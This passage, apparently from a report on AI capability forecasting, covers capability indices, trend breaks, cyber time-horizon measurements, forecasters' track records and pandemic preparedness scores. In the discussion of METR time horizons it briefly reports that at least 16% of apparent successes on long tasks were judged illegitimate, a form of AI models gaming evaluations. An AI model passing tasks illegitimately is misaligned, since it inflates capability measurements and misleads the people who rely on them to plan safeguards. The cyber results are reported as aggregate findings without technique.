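Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, built such a scale, known as a capability index. They work at Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, and at Google DeepMind. Their data were 1,324 scores that 179 models had earned on 38 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. The index gives each model a number for its capability and each benchmark a number for its difficulty, and relates the two like this:

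**expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))**

The slope describes how sharply scores on a benchmark rise as models improve. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. If the slope is 2, a model half a unit stronger should score 73%, and a model half a unit weaker should score 27%.

The researchers use a computer to find the numbers that best fit all the scores. Only the differences between these numbers matter, so they set the difficulty of one easy benchmark, WinoGrande, to zero. Two models can be compared without taking the same test, as long as other models link the tests they did take. On this scale GPT-4 gets 1.60 and GPT-5 gets 2.65. The formula contains no dates, so any steady rise in capability over time comes from the scores and not from an assumption.

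A single score doesn't show where a model is specialised. Claude models did better than the index predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images. The formula also shows why easy tests barely distinguish between strong models. With a slope of 2, a model three units above a benchmark's difficulty should score 99.8% and a model half a unit stronger should score 99.9%, a difference that a few badly written questions would hide.

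Ho and colleagues look for a trend break by calculating a slope ratio, which is the slope of the later trend line divided by the slope of the earlier one. Anthropic later did the same for Claude Mythos Preview. Ho and colleagues include only models that set a record at release, use a computer to choose the date that separates the two lines, and count a ratio above 2 as an acceleration.

### The break in 2024

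The best models gained 0.352 units a year before an estimated break in April 2024 and 0.689 units a year afterwards. The later rate is 1.95 times the earlier one, just short of the researchers' threshold for detecting an acceleration. Plans based on the earlier trend would still have badly underestimated progress after the break.

The index also predicts time horizons (the length of task a model can complete) fairly well, so the researchers converted its units into time horizons. Their conversion implies that time horizons were doubling about every 6.4 months before the break and every 3.3 months after it. METR's own measurements suggest a similar change in 2024, from doubling every seven months to doubling every four.

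Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives firmer support for a break in the trend. It compares eight kinds of curve on four measures of capability by fitting each curve to the earlier data and checking how well it predicts the later data. Three measures show strong evidence of acceleration: Epoch AI's index, METR's time horizons and a combined score on mathematics tests. Two separate lines described all three best, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, and one for all other models. Reasoning models started higher and then improved two to three times as fast. On this account, capabilities both jumped and began to improve faster in 2024.

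A curve that can bend but cannot step upwards may show a sudden step as a bend that starts too early. That may also explain why the bend is dated to April 2024, several months before the first reasoning models came out.

The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It is a set of unusual machine-learning problems on which a model gets only five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed an acceleration. But the three measures that did show one mostly cover mathematics and programming, where developers can use reinforcement learning most easily because a computer can check the answers. A health department that uses AI to summarise referral letters cannot assume that AI's progress on this task also accelerated.

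### A doubling time that fell by almost half

The AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models for the UK government, tracks dangerous cyber skills separately. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports the length of cybersecurity tasks that models complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert needs. AISI timed experts on over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. On this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5 could handle tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

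In November 2025 AISI estimated that this time horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, counting from late 2024. The difference sounds modest until it compounds:

**growth in a year = 2^(12 ÷ doubling time in months)**

The horizon grows 2.8 times in a year under the November estimate of an eight-month doubling time, and 5.9 times under the February estimate of 4.7 months. Going from 16 minutes to eight hours takes about 4.9 doublings. If a bank wanted stronger defences in place before models could handle eight-hour tasks, the revised estimate would cut its preparation time by 16 months, from 39 to 23.

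The revised doubling time doesn't depend on any single model, as it stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when AISI left out one model at a time. But the estimate was soon out of date, because Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both performed well above even the faster trend. Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at all six of AISI's longest tasks, each of which takes an expert at least eight hours. On these tasks, the bank's 23 months had fallen to less than one year, counted from the release of Sonnet 4.5.

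The test has only six tasks, so it cannot measure the full ability of a model that completes them all. AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, because without a limit the strongest models succeed too often for it to calculate a time horizon. AISI did not know whether the two models were exceptions or part of a new, faster trend.

AISI also tests models on two simulated company networks, where a model has to carry out a long series of steps without help. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed one network in six of ten attempts and the other, which no model had completed before, in three of ten. AISI concluded that notable jumps in capability "do not always require new model releases", since a later version of the same model can be much stronger.

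Attackers can also gain ability by spending more. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt on the simulated networks and expected results to keep improving beyond that, especially for recent models. The same model is therefore more dangerous when an attacker has a larger budget, which a single score at release cannot reflect.

### How far ahead Mythos Preview was

Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave only to selected partners, is the best test of whether recent progress has included a jump. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen benchmarks into an index of cybersecurity capability. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval: three to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (one to five months).

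Even the low end of three months would matter to an organisation with little time to spare, and 13 months is longer than a yearly assessment cycle. The two intervals overlap, so the data do not completely rule out that the models were equally far ahead of the trend. AISI's results support the same conclusion as Epoch AI's, but the two are not fully independent, because Epoch AI's index includes AISI's tests.

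Across all skills, the lead looks smaller. Anthropic gave the figures in its system card for Claude Opus 4.7, which came out the week after Mythos Preview. It fitted a line to its eight record-setting models up to Opus 4.6 and found a gain of about 13.6 points a year on its own version of the index. Mythos Preview was about 5.8 points above that line:

**5.8 ÷ 13.6 × 12 = about 5 months ahead of the trend**

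The jump barely shows in METR's time horizons for software tasks. AISI calculates from METR's data that the horizons had been doubling every 4.2 months since late 2024, or every four months with Mythos Preview included. METR's tasks may have been too short to show a larger jump. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* estimates that Mythos Preview would succeed half the time on tasks of about 40 hours, but METR's longest task was 30 hours.

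Anthropic's slope ratio of 1.86 to 4.3 suggests a larger jump than a five-month lead does, but the high end rests on very little data. With the break at Opus 4.5, the yearly gain rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points. With the break at Opus 4.6, it rises from 15.7 to 67.4, but the later line covers only two models, released two months apart. Over such a short interval, almost any large step produces a steep yearly rate. Anthropic noted that its trend line had few data points and that another reasonable choice of benchmarks could make Mythos Preview look stronger or weaker.

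### What the sceptics got right

Some sceptics thought Anthropic had exaggerated. They argued that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cybersecurity tests and that no catastrophe followed GPT-5.5's release.

According to Epoch AI, part of the disagreement came from confusing two versions of Mythos Preview. Some testers had measured only an early version, which was close to GPT-5.5 in capability. The version that Anthropic's partners received in April was much stronger. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 also both scored near the maximum on many of the tests first used to compare them, and the gap became clear once researchers published harder tests.

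Those harder tests mostly measure how well a model can turn a known software weakness into a working attack. Finding unknown weaknesses is a different skill, and here the sceptics have a better case. Among 21 notable organisations, the number of serious weaknesses on public record was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. Anthropic was giving its partners up to $100 million in credits to search for weaknesses at the time, which makes the increase weaker evidence of a jump. Earlier models might have found many of the same weaknesses if people had used them to search as hard.

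The best check on this comes from curl, widely used free software that its maintainers had reportedly already searched with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor weakness in curl and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found more than the earlier tools had. But Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, rated the model as highly as elite security researchers, though the model found no new kinds of weakness.

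Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview was a large advance in building attacks, and that its lead in finding weaknesses probably came more from fewer false alarms and better judgement of which weaknesses were serious. This seems fair, and it means that AI can jump in one skill without clearly jumping in a closely related one. A general index is therefore a poor guide to the particular threat an organisation faces.

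The distinction between ability and spending matters less to defenders than to researchers. Defenders need to repair their systems urgently whether a new model found the weaknesses or somebody spent heavily on running an old one. But the two call for different warnings, because a tester can measure a new model's ability before release, while outsiders are unlikely to know that a company has decided to spend $100 million on a search.

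### A step up, or a faster climb

A single model far above the trend could be a one-off step or the start of a trend break. Only later models can show which, and Anthropic released several over the following months.

Opus 4.7 was only about one point above the old trend line, or less than a month ahead. The blog post *Opus 4.7 Part 1* takes this as a sign that Mythos Preview was ahead because it is larger. If so, the jump came from a decision to build a larger model and does not necessarily mean that Anthropic's research had sped up.

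However, Opus 4.7 is weak evidence about the trend. Anthropic described it as less broadly capable than Mythos Preview, and because it set no record, it does not count toward the slope ratio. It also came out too soon after Mythos Preview to show whether that model was speeding up research.

Opus 4.8 was on the old trend too, but in July 2026 Opus 5 became the first Opus model above it. Anthropic saw no further change in slope, though it said the results were inconclusive. In September it published new index scores with the system card for Mythos 5.1.

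| Model | Score published in July | Score published in September | 95% interval in September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 161.3 | 159.5 | 156.3–165.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 162.1 | 160.7 | 157.4–167.1 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | not yet released | 162.0 | 158.2–169.0 |

The scores of the older models changed because Anthropic recalculates the whole index whenever it adds models and tests. Mythos 5's score fell 1.8 points between July and September, or about a month and a half of progress at the old rate. The interval for Mythos 5.1 is almost 11 points wide, or more than nine months of progress at that rate. An index this uncertain can show that a model is well above the trend, but it cannot rank these three models with any confidence.

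The distance from the old trend line matters more. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 was above the line by about as much as the other recent Mythos models, and that the gains since Mythos Preview matched the earlier pace. If progress had permanently sped up, the distance should have kept growing. By September, then, the index suggested a one-time jump, followed by progress at the old rate from a higher level.

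METR's November assessment points towards a trend break instead. METR found that Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributed most of the speed-up to AI helping with the research. Almost all of that earlier period falls after the 2024 break, so this would be a second acceleration.

A one-off step may explain part of the difference between the two findings. Suppose models normally gain 13.6 points a year, and in one year a single model adds a further 5.8. Comparing the start and end of that year would show a gain of 19.4 points, 1.4 times the usual rate, even though the underlying trend had not changed. A step of that size would explain only part of a doubling of the rate, though this is only an illustration because METR used other measures.

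METR could also see evidence that no public index includes. Anthropic had warned in September that its indicators lag behind events and that a very recent acceleration would be hard to detect with them. METR's estimate therefore deserves more weight for the autumn.

The case for a trend break in 2024 is strong, at least in mathematics and programming. There is also good evidence for a jump in spring 2026, mainly in the ability to build cyberattacks. A second break later in 2026 is plausible.

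### How long a real break takes to show

Ho and colleagues tried their test on simulated data. They generated models that gained 0.55 units a year up to a chosen date and then improved twice as fast, added random noise, and recorded how long the test took to detect the change. With moderate noise, it took two to three months.

Noise had the biggest effect on detection time, which increased about fourfold when the researchers raised noise from half the usual level to four times the usual level. Accelerations larger than a doubling were hardly any easier to detect, probably because the test still requires enough new models to be released.

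The test also raised many false alarms. On invented data with no acceleration, it reported one 38% of the time on average, with rates from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. At the average rate, if a real acceleration occurred in one of every five periods tested and the test caught them all, about 60% of its alarms would still be false. The researchers therefore recommend using it to flag cases for further investigation.

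An estimate of two to three months is probably optimistic for anyone watching one developer. The researchers' invented example has 600 models over about ten years, whereas Anthropic's trend line up to Opus 4.6 rested on eight. The real cases took much longer. The 2024 break appeared in their paper more than a year and a half after it happened, partly because nobody had built the index before. With Mythos Preview, five months of releases passed before the data suggested that April's jump was a one-off step, and METR's assessment reopened the question two months after that.

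Better statistics would help, but only up to a point. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, calculated how quickly an ideal observer could recognise a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research. This observer sees every improvement and the exact time it arrives, and knows how often improvements normally come. The observer has to decide between two possibilities: improvements keep arriving at the normal rate, or each one makes the next arrive sooner by a known percentage. For an error rate of 5%, the number of improvements the observer has to see is approximately:

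**improvements needed = 3.19 ÷ (ln(1 + speed-up per improvement))^(2/3)**

The observer needs about 44 improvements if each makes the next arrive 2% faster, but only eight or nine if each makes the next arrive 31% faster.

Real observers are in a worse position because they see finished models instead of individual improvements, don't know when an acceleration might start, and have to check repeatedly, which adds false alarms. If they also have to estimate the normal rate, they may need about 1.6 times as many observations, though Li and colleagues have not proved this. The formula describes a simplified model of research and does not predict any dates.

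The model does show how little time may be left once the signal is clear. In it, a feedback loop leads to infinite progress at a finite date. The equations stop being realistic at that point, but the date is still a useful marker. When improvements are small and frequent, as in the 2% case, the observer recognises the acceleration with roughly 40% of the expected time before that date still left. In the 31% case, progress comes in a few large steps and takes the fewest observations to recognise, but only about 9% of the time is left after nine improvements.

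## How well forecasters have anticipated jumps

When AI progress speeds up, the evidence takes months to become clear, so an organisation that waits for it will start preparing late. It could act on forecasts instead, but gradual preparation would then work only if forecasters could predict roughly when an ability will arrive, early enough for the organisation to reach the next maturity stage first. Grey and Segerie (2025) write in *The AI Risk Spectrum* that capabilities often emerge faster than experts expect, and that this leaves safety measures behind. The record of public, dated forecasts is more mixed.

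### A score that arrived three years early

In August 2021, Berkeley professor Jacob Steinhardt's research group started a prize contest in which professional forecasters on the platform Hypermind predicted AI scores on four benchmarks for every June from 2022 to 2025. One benchmark was MATH, a set of mathematics contest problems on which the best AI score was then 6.9%. The forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022, but the actual score was 50.3%, according to Steinhardt's *AI forecasting one year in* (2022).

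One model, Minerva, accounted for almost all of the rise, and its developers published the score on the contest's cut-off date. If the cut-off had been a day earlier, the record would still have been about 7% and the forecast would have been too high.

On MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, the Hypermind forecasters expected a score of 57.1%, and the result was about 68%. The MMLU and MATH results both lay far outside the range they had thought likely. The platform limited how wide a range they could enter, which explains part of the miss. But Samotsvety, a second group Steinhardt paid, had no such limit and still gave AI only about a one-in-four chance of passing 50% on MATH by 2026. The Hypermind forecasters had expected AI to reach that level in June 2025, and it did so three years earlier. However, AI's resistance to images designed to fool it improved more slowly than they expected.

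The next round of forecasts was more accurate. Steinhardt's *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) reports that the MATH record rose to 69.6%, near the middle of the range Steinhardt had predicted. Users of the forecasting website Metaculus did slightly better. However, they all made these forecasts in July 2022, just after Minerva came out, so they were predicting the progress that followed a jump. In a separate tournament, "superforecasters", people with a strong record on general questions, had failed to foresee Minerva and had at first put the chance of the MATH record passing 55% by 2024 at only 5%.

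OpenAI's o3 caused a similar surprise in December 2024. It raised the record on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, from 2% to about 24% less than two months after the benchmark came out. On ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, o3 scored 76%, up from 5% for GPT-4o, according to ARC Prize, which runs the test.

### What forecasters got right about 2025

Around the time of o3's announcement, 421 survey respondents predicted how far AI would advance by the end of 2025. Most had some professional or academic experience in AI, and half expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median answers with the outcomes. The survey had no question about ARC-AGI.

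| Question | Value when the survey began | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, open-ended machine-learning problems (1 = human experts) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath | 2% (24% after o3) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified, repairs to real software | 55% (72% after o3) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, tasks from hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
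| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

This respectable record counts against the idea that experts are always too slow. The FrontierMath forecast was almost exact, although many respondents probably knew about o3 by the time they answered.

The forecasters did worst on Cybench, the benchmark closest to a real threat, where they underestimated scores by 20 percentage points. They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from medium to high in 2025, which it did. One outcome does not prove a 30% forecast wrong, but many forecasters were wrong to doubt that AI models would give non-experts meaningful help with such weapons. On both questions, some also expected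 companies to avoid reporting results that would attract scrutiny. An organisation that relied on the survey would have been well prepared for general progress but late in preparing for the abilities that call for safeguards.

*Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* reports a similar split in a different tournament. Metaculus users showed no overall bias in forecasting AI progress, but they underestimated benchmark scores and overestimated growth in computing power and the number of publications.

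### A year-end forecast that looked too low by spring

Ajeya Cotra, who came third of the 421, had overestimated progress on almost every benchmark in the survey except FrontierMath. On 14 January 2026, she published new forecasts on the blog Planned Obsolescence. METR's longest reported time horizon at a 50% success rate was then 4 hours 49 minutes, and the long-run trend pointed to a little under 20 hours by the end of 2026. Cotra raised this to 24 hours in case progress had sped up, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40.

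In February, METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 14.5 hours, then lowered the estimate to about 12 hours in March after correcting an error, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. Cotra soon wrote on Planned Obsolescence that the forecast already felt much too conservative, and guessed that the true figure would pass 100 hours by the end of the year.

The size of this miss is uncertain. METR had few tasks long enough to challenge Opus 4.6, so its 95% interval for the model's time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Metavert reports that reviewers also judged at least 16% of apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours to be illegitimate. Such successes make long time horizons look longer than they are. Metavert also reports that METR currently estimates a doubling time of 129 days. At that rate, a 12-hour time horizon in February would reach 24 hours around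 June, half a year before Cotra expected, and about 70 hours by the end of December.

Nobody can check this against METR's own measurements. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that METR increased its number of long tasks from 14 to 31 in January. But by May, when METR added Claude Mythos Preview, its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The indirect estimate from Anthropic's capability index put Mythos Preview at about 40 hours in April, which already matched Cotra's 80th percentile for December.

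### What a panel of experts expected

Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its regular panel of AI experts and superforecasters about time horizons. It used METR's stricter measure, which requires an 80% success rate. The record on that measure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives median end-of-year forecasts of 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for Mythos Preview.

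The experts' median implies a doubling about every seven months, which was METR's original estimate for the years since 2019. By 2026, METR's data showed a much faster pace. The forecasters may have kept using an outdated trend or expected progress to slow.

Their longer-range forecasts suggest the second explanation. The median expert expected a model to reliably complete eight-hour tasks by 2030, and the median superforecaster expected this by 2028. At a doubling time of 129 days, progress from three-hour tasks to eight-hour tasks takes only about six months.

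The panel also forecast when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive. The institute defined AGI as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation at no more than five times the cost. Among those assuming it comes this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster said 2047. The experts' answers implied a 25% chance of AGI by 2039.

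Dates this distant are a poor basis for scheduling safeguards. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, note that in another large survey the experts' median date for human-level AI moved 13 years closer between two rounds held a year apart. Too few such forecasts have come due to show which forecasters are reliable. Individual forecasters also revise their dates. Researchers at the AI Futures Project, known for the scenario *AI 2027*, moved theirs later during 2025 and then earlier in 2026, according to *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026*. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, forecasts when there will be an AI that companies would prefer to all their human software engineers, and in a single quarter he moved his median date from late 2029 to mid-2028 (AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026)). Many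 organisations would need less time to prepare than the more than a year by which that date moved.

### From contest problems to hundreds of open ones

According to The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Month AI Conquered Math*, the mathematician Daniel Litt judged in January 2026 that AI was at about the level of a contest problem. The same month, Cotra predicted that by December AI probably still could not write a paper from scratch that a top mathematics or theoretical computer science journal would publish.

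Over the next nine months, the evidence changed quickly.

- In February, a challenge called First Proof gave entrants a week to have their AI models solve ten research-level questions. By then, wrote Quanta Magazine in *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), mathematicians' shock at AI had turned into something more like wonder.
- In June, the best model got six or seven of ten new First Proof questions basically right, which Howlett (2026), in *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*, reported as a mediocre grade.
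- In August, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model, Astra, had solved ten major open problems. The computing would have cost customers roughly $2,000, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*.
- On 6 October, OpenAI released results on 372 open problems from most areas of mathematics.

By OpenAI's count, its model fully solved 63% of the 372 problems and special cases of another 27% (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, *On mass-produced math*, 2026). OpenAI withdrew three of the proofs within days, and 14 others needed repairs. Leech and colleagues count at least three results at the level of a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. One mathematician said in The New York Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’: Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release* (2026), "If a human did this, it would be an instant Fields Medal."

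Cotra was only about 80% sure of the forecast on mathematics papers, so its failure alone is weak evidence about Cotra's judgement. The size of the miss is more informative, because Cotra had thought even one such paper unlikely and OpenAI released hundreds of results in a day.

Part of the explanation is that OpenAI tried many problems. Leech and colleagues say that it gave its model about 4,000, so the model got results on roughly 9% of them. Each result took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, which they very roughly price at $100 to $1,000. When attempts are that cheap, a company can get hundreds of successes from a model that usually fails. Forecasters who ask only whether AI can do something will miss the effect of making so many attempts.

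There was only a little warning. Anyone who took the June results seriously had four months, but waiting for the August announcement cut that to two.

### Plateaus and promises that did not arrive

Some forecasters underestimated progress because they thought it was about to slow. In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani challenged METR's conclusion that time horizons grow exponentially in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* They fitted an S-shaped curve to 15 leading models and found that its midpoint, after which growth slows, was 6 June 2025.

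They also proposed a model in which two technologies multiply each other's effects:

**time horizon = scale × base ability × (1 + weight × reasoning ability)**

Base ability comes from training larger models on more data, and reasoning ability from training them to work through problems. Each follows its own S-curve. As base ability levels off, reasoning ability takes over, so total progress can look exponential for years and then stall unless somebody invents a third technology. The forecast puts the midpoint of the base ability curve in November 2024 and that of the reasoning curve in June 2026. It would differ clearly from METR's forecast after about July 2026.

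Later results contradict the first curve. Its ceiling is twice its height at the midpoint. GPT-5 came out two months after the estimated midpoint with a time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, so the ceiling could not be much above four and a half hours. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in the month that the paper appeared, and even the low end of METR's interval, 5.3 hours, is above that ceiling. METR had warned about this kind of fit. The early part of an S-curve looks exponential, so small differences in the data can change the estimated ceiling by a huge amount.

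The two-part forecast is harder to test because METR has not published time horizons for the newest models, but so far there is no sign of a plateau. Anthropic's capability index kept rising at its earlier pace until at least September, and in November METR judged that Anthropic's progress had sped up. OpenAI's mathematics release also came after the predicted slowdown should have begun.

Ge and colleagues had said they wanted to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, not to make a rigorous forecast. Their warning that the trend depends on new breakthroughs is still reasonable. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* also predicts that the pace will slow in 2026 or 2027, once developers spend a sizeable share of their computing on reinforcement learning and can no longer increase it as quickly.

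Forecasts of AI's effects on the world have often been too early. Elon Musk said chatbots would become smarter than humans in 2025, Sam Altman of OpenAI thought fully autonomous AIs would enter the workforce that year, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted AI would be writing 90% of all software code by the year's end. None of this had happened by mid-January 2026, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Four Predictions on How AI Will Transform Your World This Year* (2026). Some respondents to the 2025 survey expected job losses to make AI a leading public concern within the year, but that did not happen either. Anthropic has also predicted extremely powerful AI by early 2027. A researcher gave this a chance of around 6% in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*

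Company leaders have commercial reasons to promise rapid progress, but this does not explain every early forecast. An AI model may be able to do a job long before organisations change their work to use it. Yet forecasts in the 2025 survey underestimated revenue by almost half, so adoption does not always lag behind expectations.

### Whether more data would help

Forecasters might do better with more information, and a study of electronic components offers a rare long-term test of this. In *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026) used 1.74 million product records to track the best available performance on measures such as memory speed. They counted an advance whenever it improved by more than about 26% between consecutive observations, usually a year apart.

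In 29 capabilities chosen for close study, 49 of 63 episodes of advance (77.8%) lasted a single year. Over the three years beginning with an advance, an average of 79.3% of the improvement came in the first year. Big improvements therefore seldom started with a smaller one that could have served as a warning, although yearly data would hide a build-up over a few months.

The researchers then tried to predict advances in 204 capabilities for each year from 2005 to 2023, using only earlier data. One statistical model used four facts about each capability's history. The other added twenty market indicators, such as competition between manufacturers. They scored each model by how often it ranked a case with an advance above a case without one, so random guessing would score 0.5. The extra indicators lowered the score in 15 of 19 years, and by 0.042 on average. They also made the predictions overconfident.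 When the larger model gave a chance of 30–40%, advances followed only 10% of the time.

The study covered electronic components rather than AI models, and the researchers had no data on what buyers wanted or would pay. Still, the result is a reason for caution for any organisation that hopes to foresee jumps by adding indicators to a dashboard. With few past jumps in the data, a statistical model can easily fit coincidences rather than real signals.

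AI models are not yet reliable forecasters either. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested six models on questions drawn from 4,760 scientific advances. GPT-5.4 picked the right technical approach from four options 79% of the time, but did no better than chance at predicting whether an advance would happen by a given date. On average, it dated advances 9.5 months too late. Some of that delay comes from the choice of questions, which covered only advances that had happened by March 2026 and so excluded any that took longer. The same kind of selection affects the famous misses in AI forecasting, because people remember jumps that surprised them better than expected jumps that never came.

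### Which error matters most for safeguards

Forecasters can be wrong about whether progress will speed up or slow down, how large it will be by a given date, or when a particular ability will arrive. Each kind of error has a different effect on someone who plans safeguards around the forecast.

| Forecast | Main error | Effect on a plan based on it |
|---|---|---|
| MATH scores, made in 2021 | Date: three years too late | Safeguards tied to a 50% score come three years late |
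| Cotra's year-end time horizon | Size, and therefore date | Safeguards tied to 24 hours come about half a year late |
| Ge and colleagues' S-curve | Direction | The organisation may stop preparing |
| Altman's AI workers in 2025 | Date: too early | The organisation spends money sooner than it had to |

Errors about the date usually matter most, because a safeguard takes just as long to build even if the forecast date is wrong. Errors about size matter when a model unexpectedly reaches a level that requires new safeguards. A bank that expected a model to score 62% on Cybench loses nothing if the model scores 82%, provided its defences would hold against either. An error about direction can do more harm than the other two, since a board that expects a plateau may cancel the work on safeguards.

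Early and late errors also do unequal harm. An organisation that prepares too soon spends money before it needs to, and too many false alarms may make its board ignore the next one, but it still has the safeguard. If it prepares too late, it is exposed until the safeguard is in place.

Sarma and colleagues therefore advise decision-makers to prepare for a range of plausible futures, with clear triggers for reassessing their plans, instead of relying on one expected date. Suppose the health department needs nine months to prepare for an ability, and forecasters give it a 20% chance of arriving within nine months and a 50% chance within eighteen. If the department aims to be ready in eighteen months, it has a 50% chance of being too late. Starting now reduces that chance to 20%. This works only if the early end of the forecasters' range is realistic, but in 2021 the professionals' range for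 MATH was far below the score that Minerva reached ten months later.

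## Whether preparedness scores predict performance in a crisis

A stage score is supposed to show whether an organisation is ready for events it can't reliably forecast. The best test of that idea comes from public health. By late 2019, experts had scored nearly every country on its readiness for an epidemic. COVID-19 then reached almost all of them within months, so researchers could compare countries' scores with their death rates.

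### A ranking from October 2019

The Global Health Security Index came out on 24 October 2019, about two months before the World Health Organization learned of unexplained pneumonia cases in Wuhan. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit, created it with a health security centre at Johns Hopkins University, and the Economist Intelligence Unit did the research, according to NTI's *Inaugural Global Health Security Index Finds No Country Is Prepared for Epidemics* (2019).

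CIDRAP's *Inaugural Global Health Security Index notes wide readiness gaps* reports that researchers used public information to answer 140 questions about each of 195 countries. The answers fed into 34 indicators in six categories: preventing outbreaks, detecting them, responding quickly, treating the sick, following international norms, and the "risk environment", which covers political and social conditions such as government effectiveness. Each country's score out of 100 was a weighted average of the six categories.

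The world average was 40.2, and NTI concluded that no country was fully prepared. The United States ranked first with 83.5 and the United Kingdom second with 77.9, both well above the 66.7 threshold for the "most prepared" group.

The WHO has its own tool, the Joint External Evaluation (JEE), which is in effect a staged maturity model. Assessors rate a country on 49 indicators, from level 1 ("no capacity") to level 5 ("sustainable capacity"). The 96 countries that Lee, Kim and colleagues studied in *Evaluation of joint external evaluation to COVID-19 and other infectious diseases mortality* (2024) averaged 2.7. Countries that score well on one of these tools usually score well on the other.

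### Early results that pointed the wrong way

The index did poorly in its first tests. *The Global Health Security Index is not predictive of coronavirus pandemic responses* (Abbey, Khalifa and colleagues, 2020) ranked 36 mostly wealthy countries on cases, deaths, recoveries and tests up to 15 May 2020, then averaged the four ranks. Countries that ranked higher on the index tended to perform worse (rank correlation −0.41). The United States came 32nd in performance and the United Kingdom 35th. The Netherlands, third on the index, came last. New Zealand, 35th worldwide on the index, came first.

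Some of the data were poor. Recovery rates, which made up a quarter of the result, ranged from 0.35% in the Netherlands to an impossible 124% in New Zealand. But death rates also differed widely, at about 326 per million in the Netherlands and 4 per million in New Zealand.

Better-prepared countries did not consistently detect the virus sooner. Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score*, looked at the 26 countries that had reported cases from China by 20 February 2020. The most prepared countries typically found their first case 26 days after the end of December, the middle group after 30 days and the two least prepared countries after 27. The number of infected travellers a country could expect from China predicted detection time much better than its score did. The best predictor of deaths up to July was the share of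 the population aged 65 or over. Each extra percentage point was associated with a death rate about 10% higher, while neither the index nor the JEE score was a significant predictor.

Baum, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining covid-19 performance*, found that higher scores were still associated with more reported deaths per person by October 2020 (correlation 0.35). Boyce (2023), in *State-level public health preparedness indices as predictors of COVID-19 mortality outcomes*, tested two indices that rate US states and found that states scoring higher on either index also reported more COVID-19 deaths early in the pandemic. Later in 2020, higher scores on one index were associated with fewer excess deaths, but Boyce found no other significant link.

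Preparation is very unlikely to have caused these deaths. Countries with high scores tend to be rich, with older populations and many international flights. They also keep better records, so they count more of their deaths than other countries do. In Zambia, for instance, one study found ten times as many COVID-19 deaths as the official figures showed.

The relationship between preparedness scores and death rates also changed over time. *The Global Health Security Index* (Goldschmidt, 2022) compares 20 European countries, which differ less in age and record-keeping than the world as a whole. In mid-2020, countries with higher scores tended to have higher death rates (correlation +0.52). The correlation had disappeared by the end of that year and reversed by the end of 2021 (−0.71). Bulgaria, the Czech Republic, Hungary and Slovakia were among the five countries with the lowest death rates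 in July 2020 and among the five with the highest a year later.

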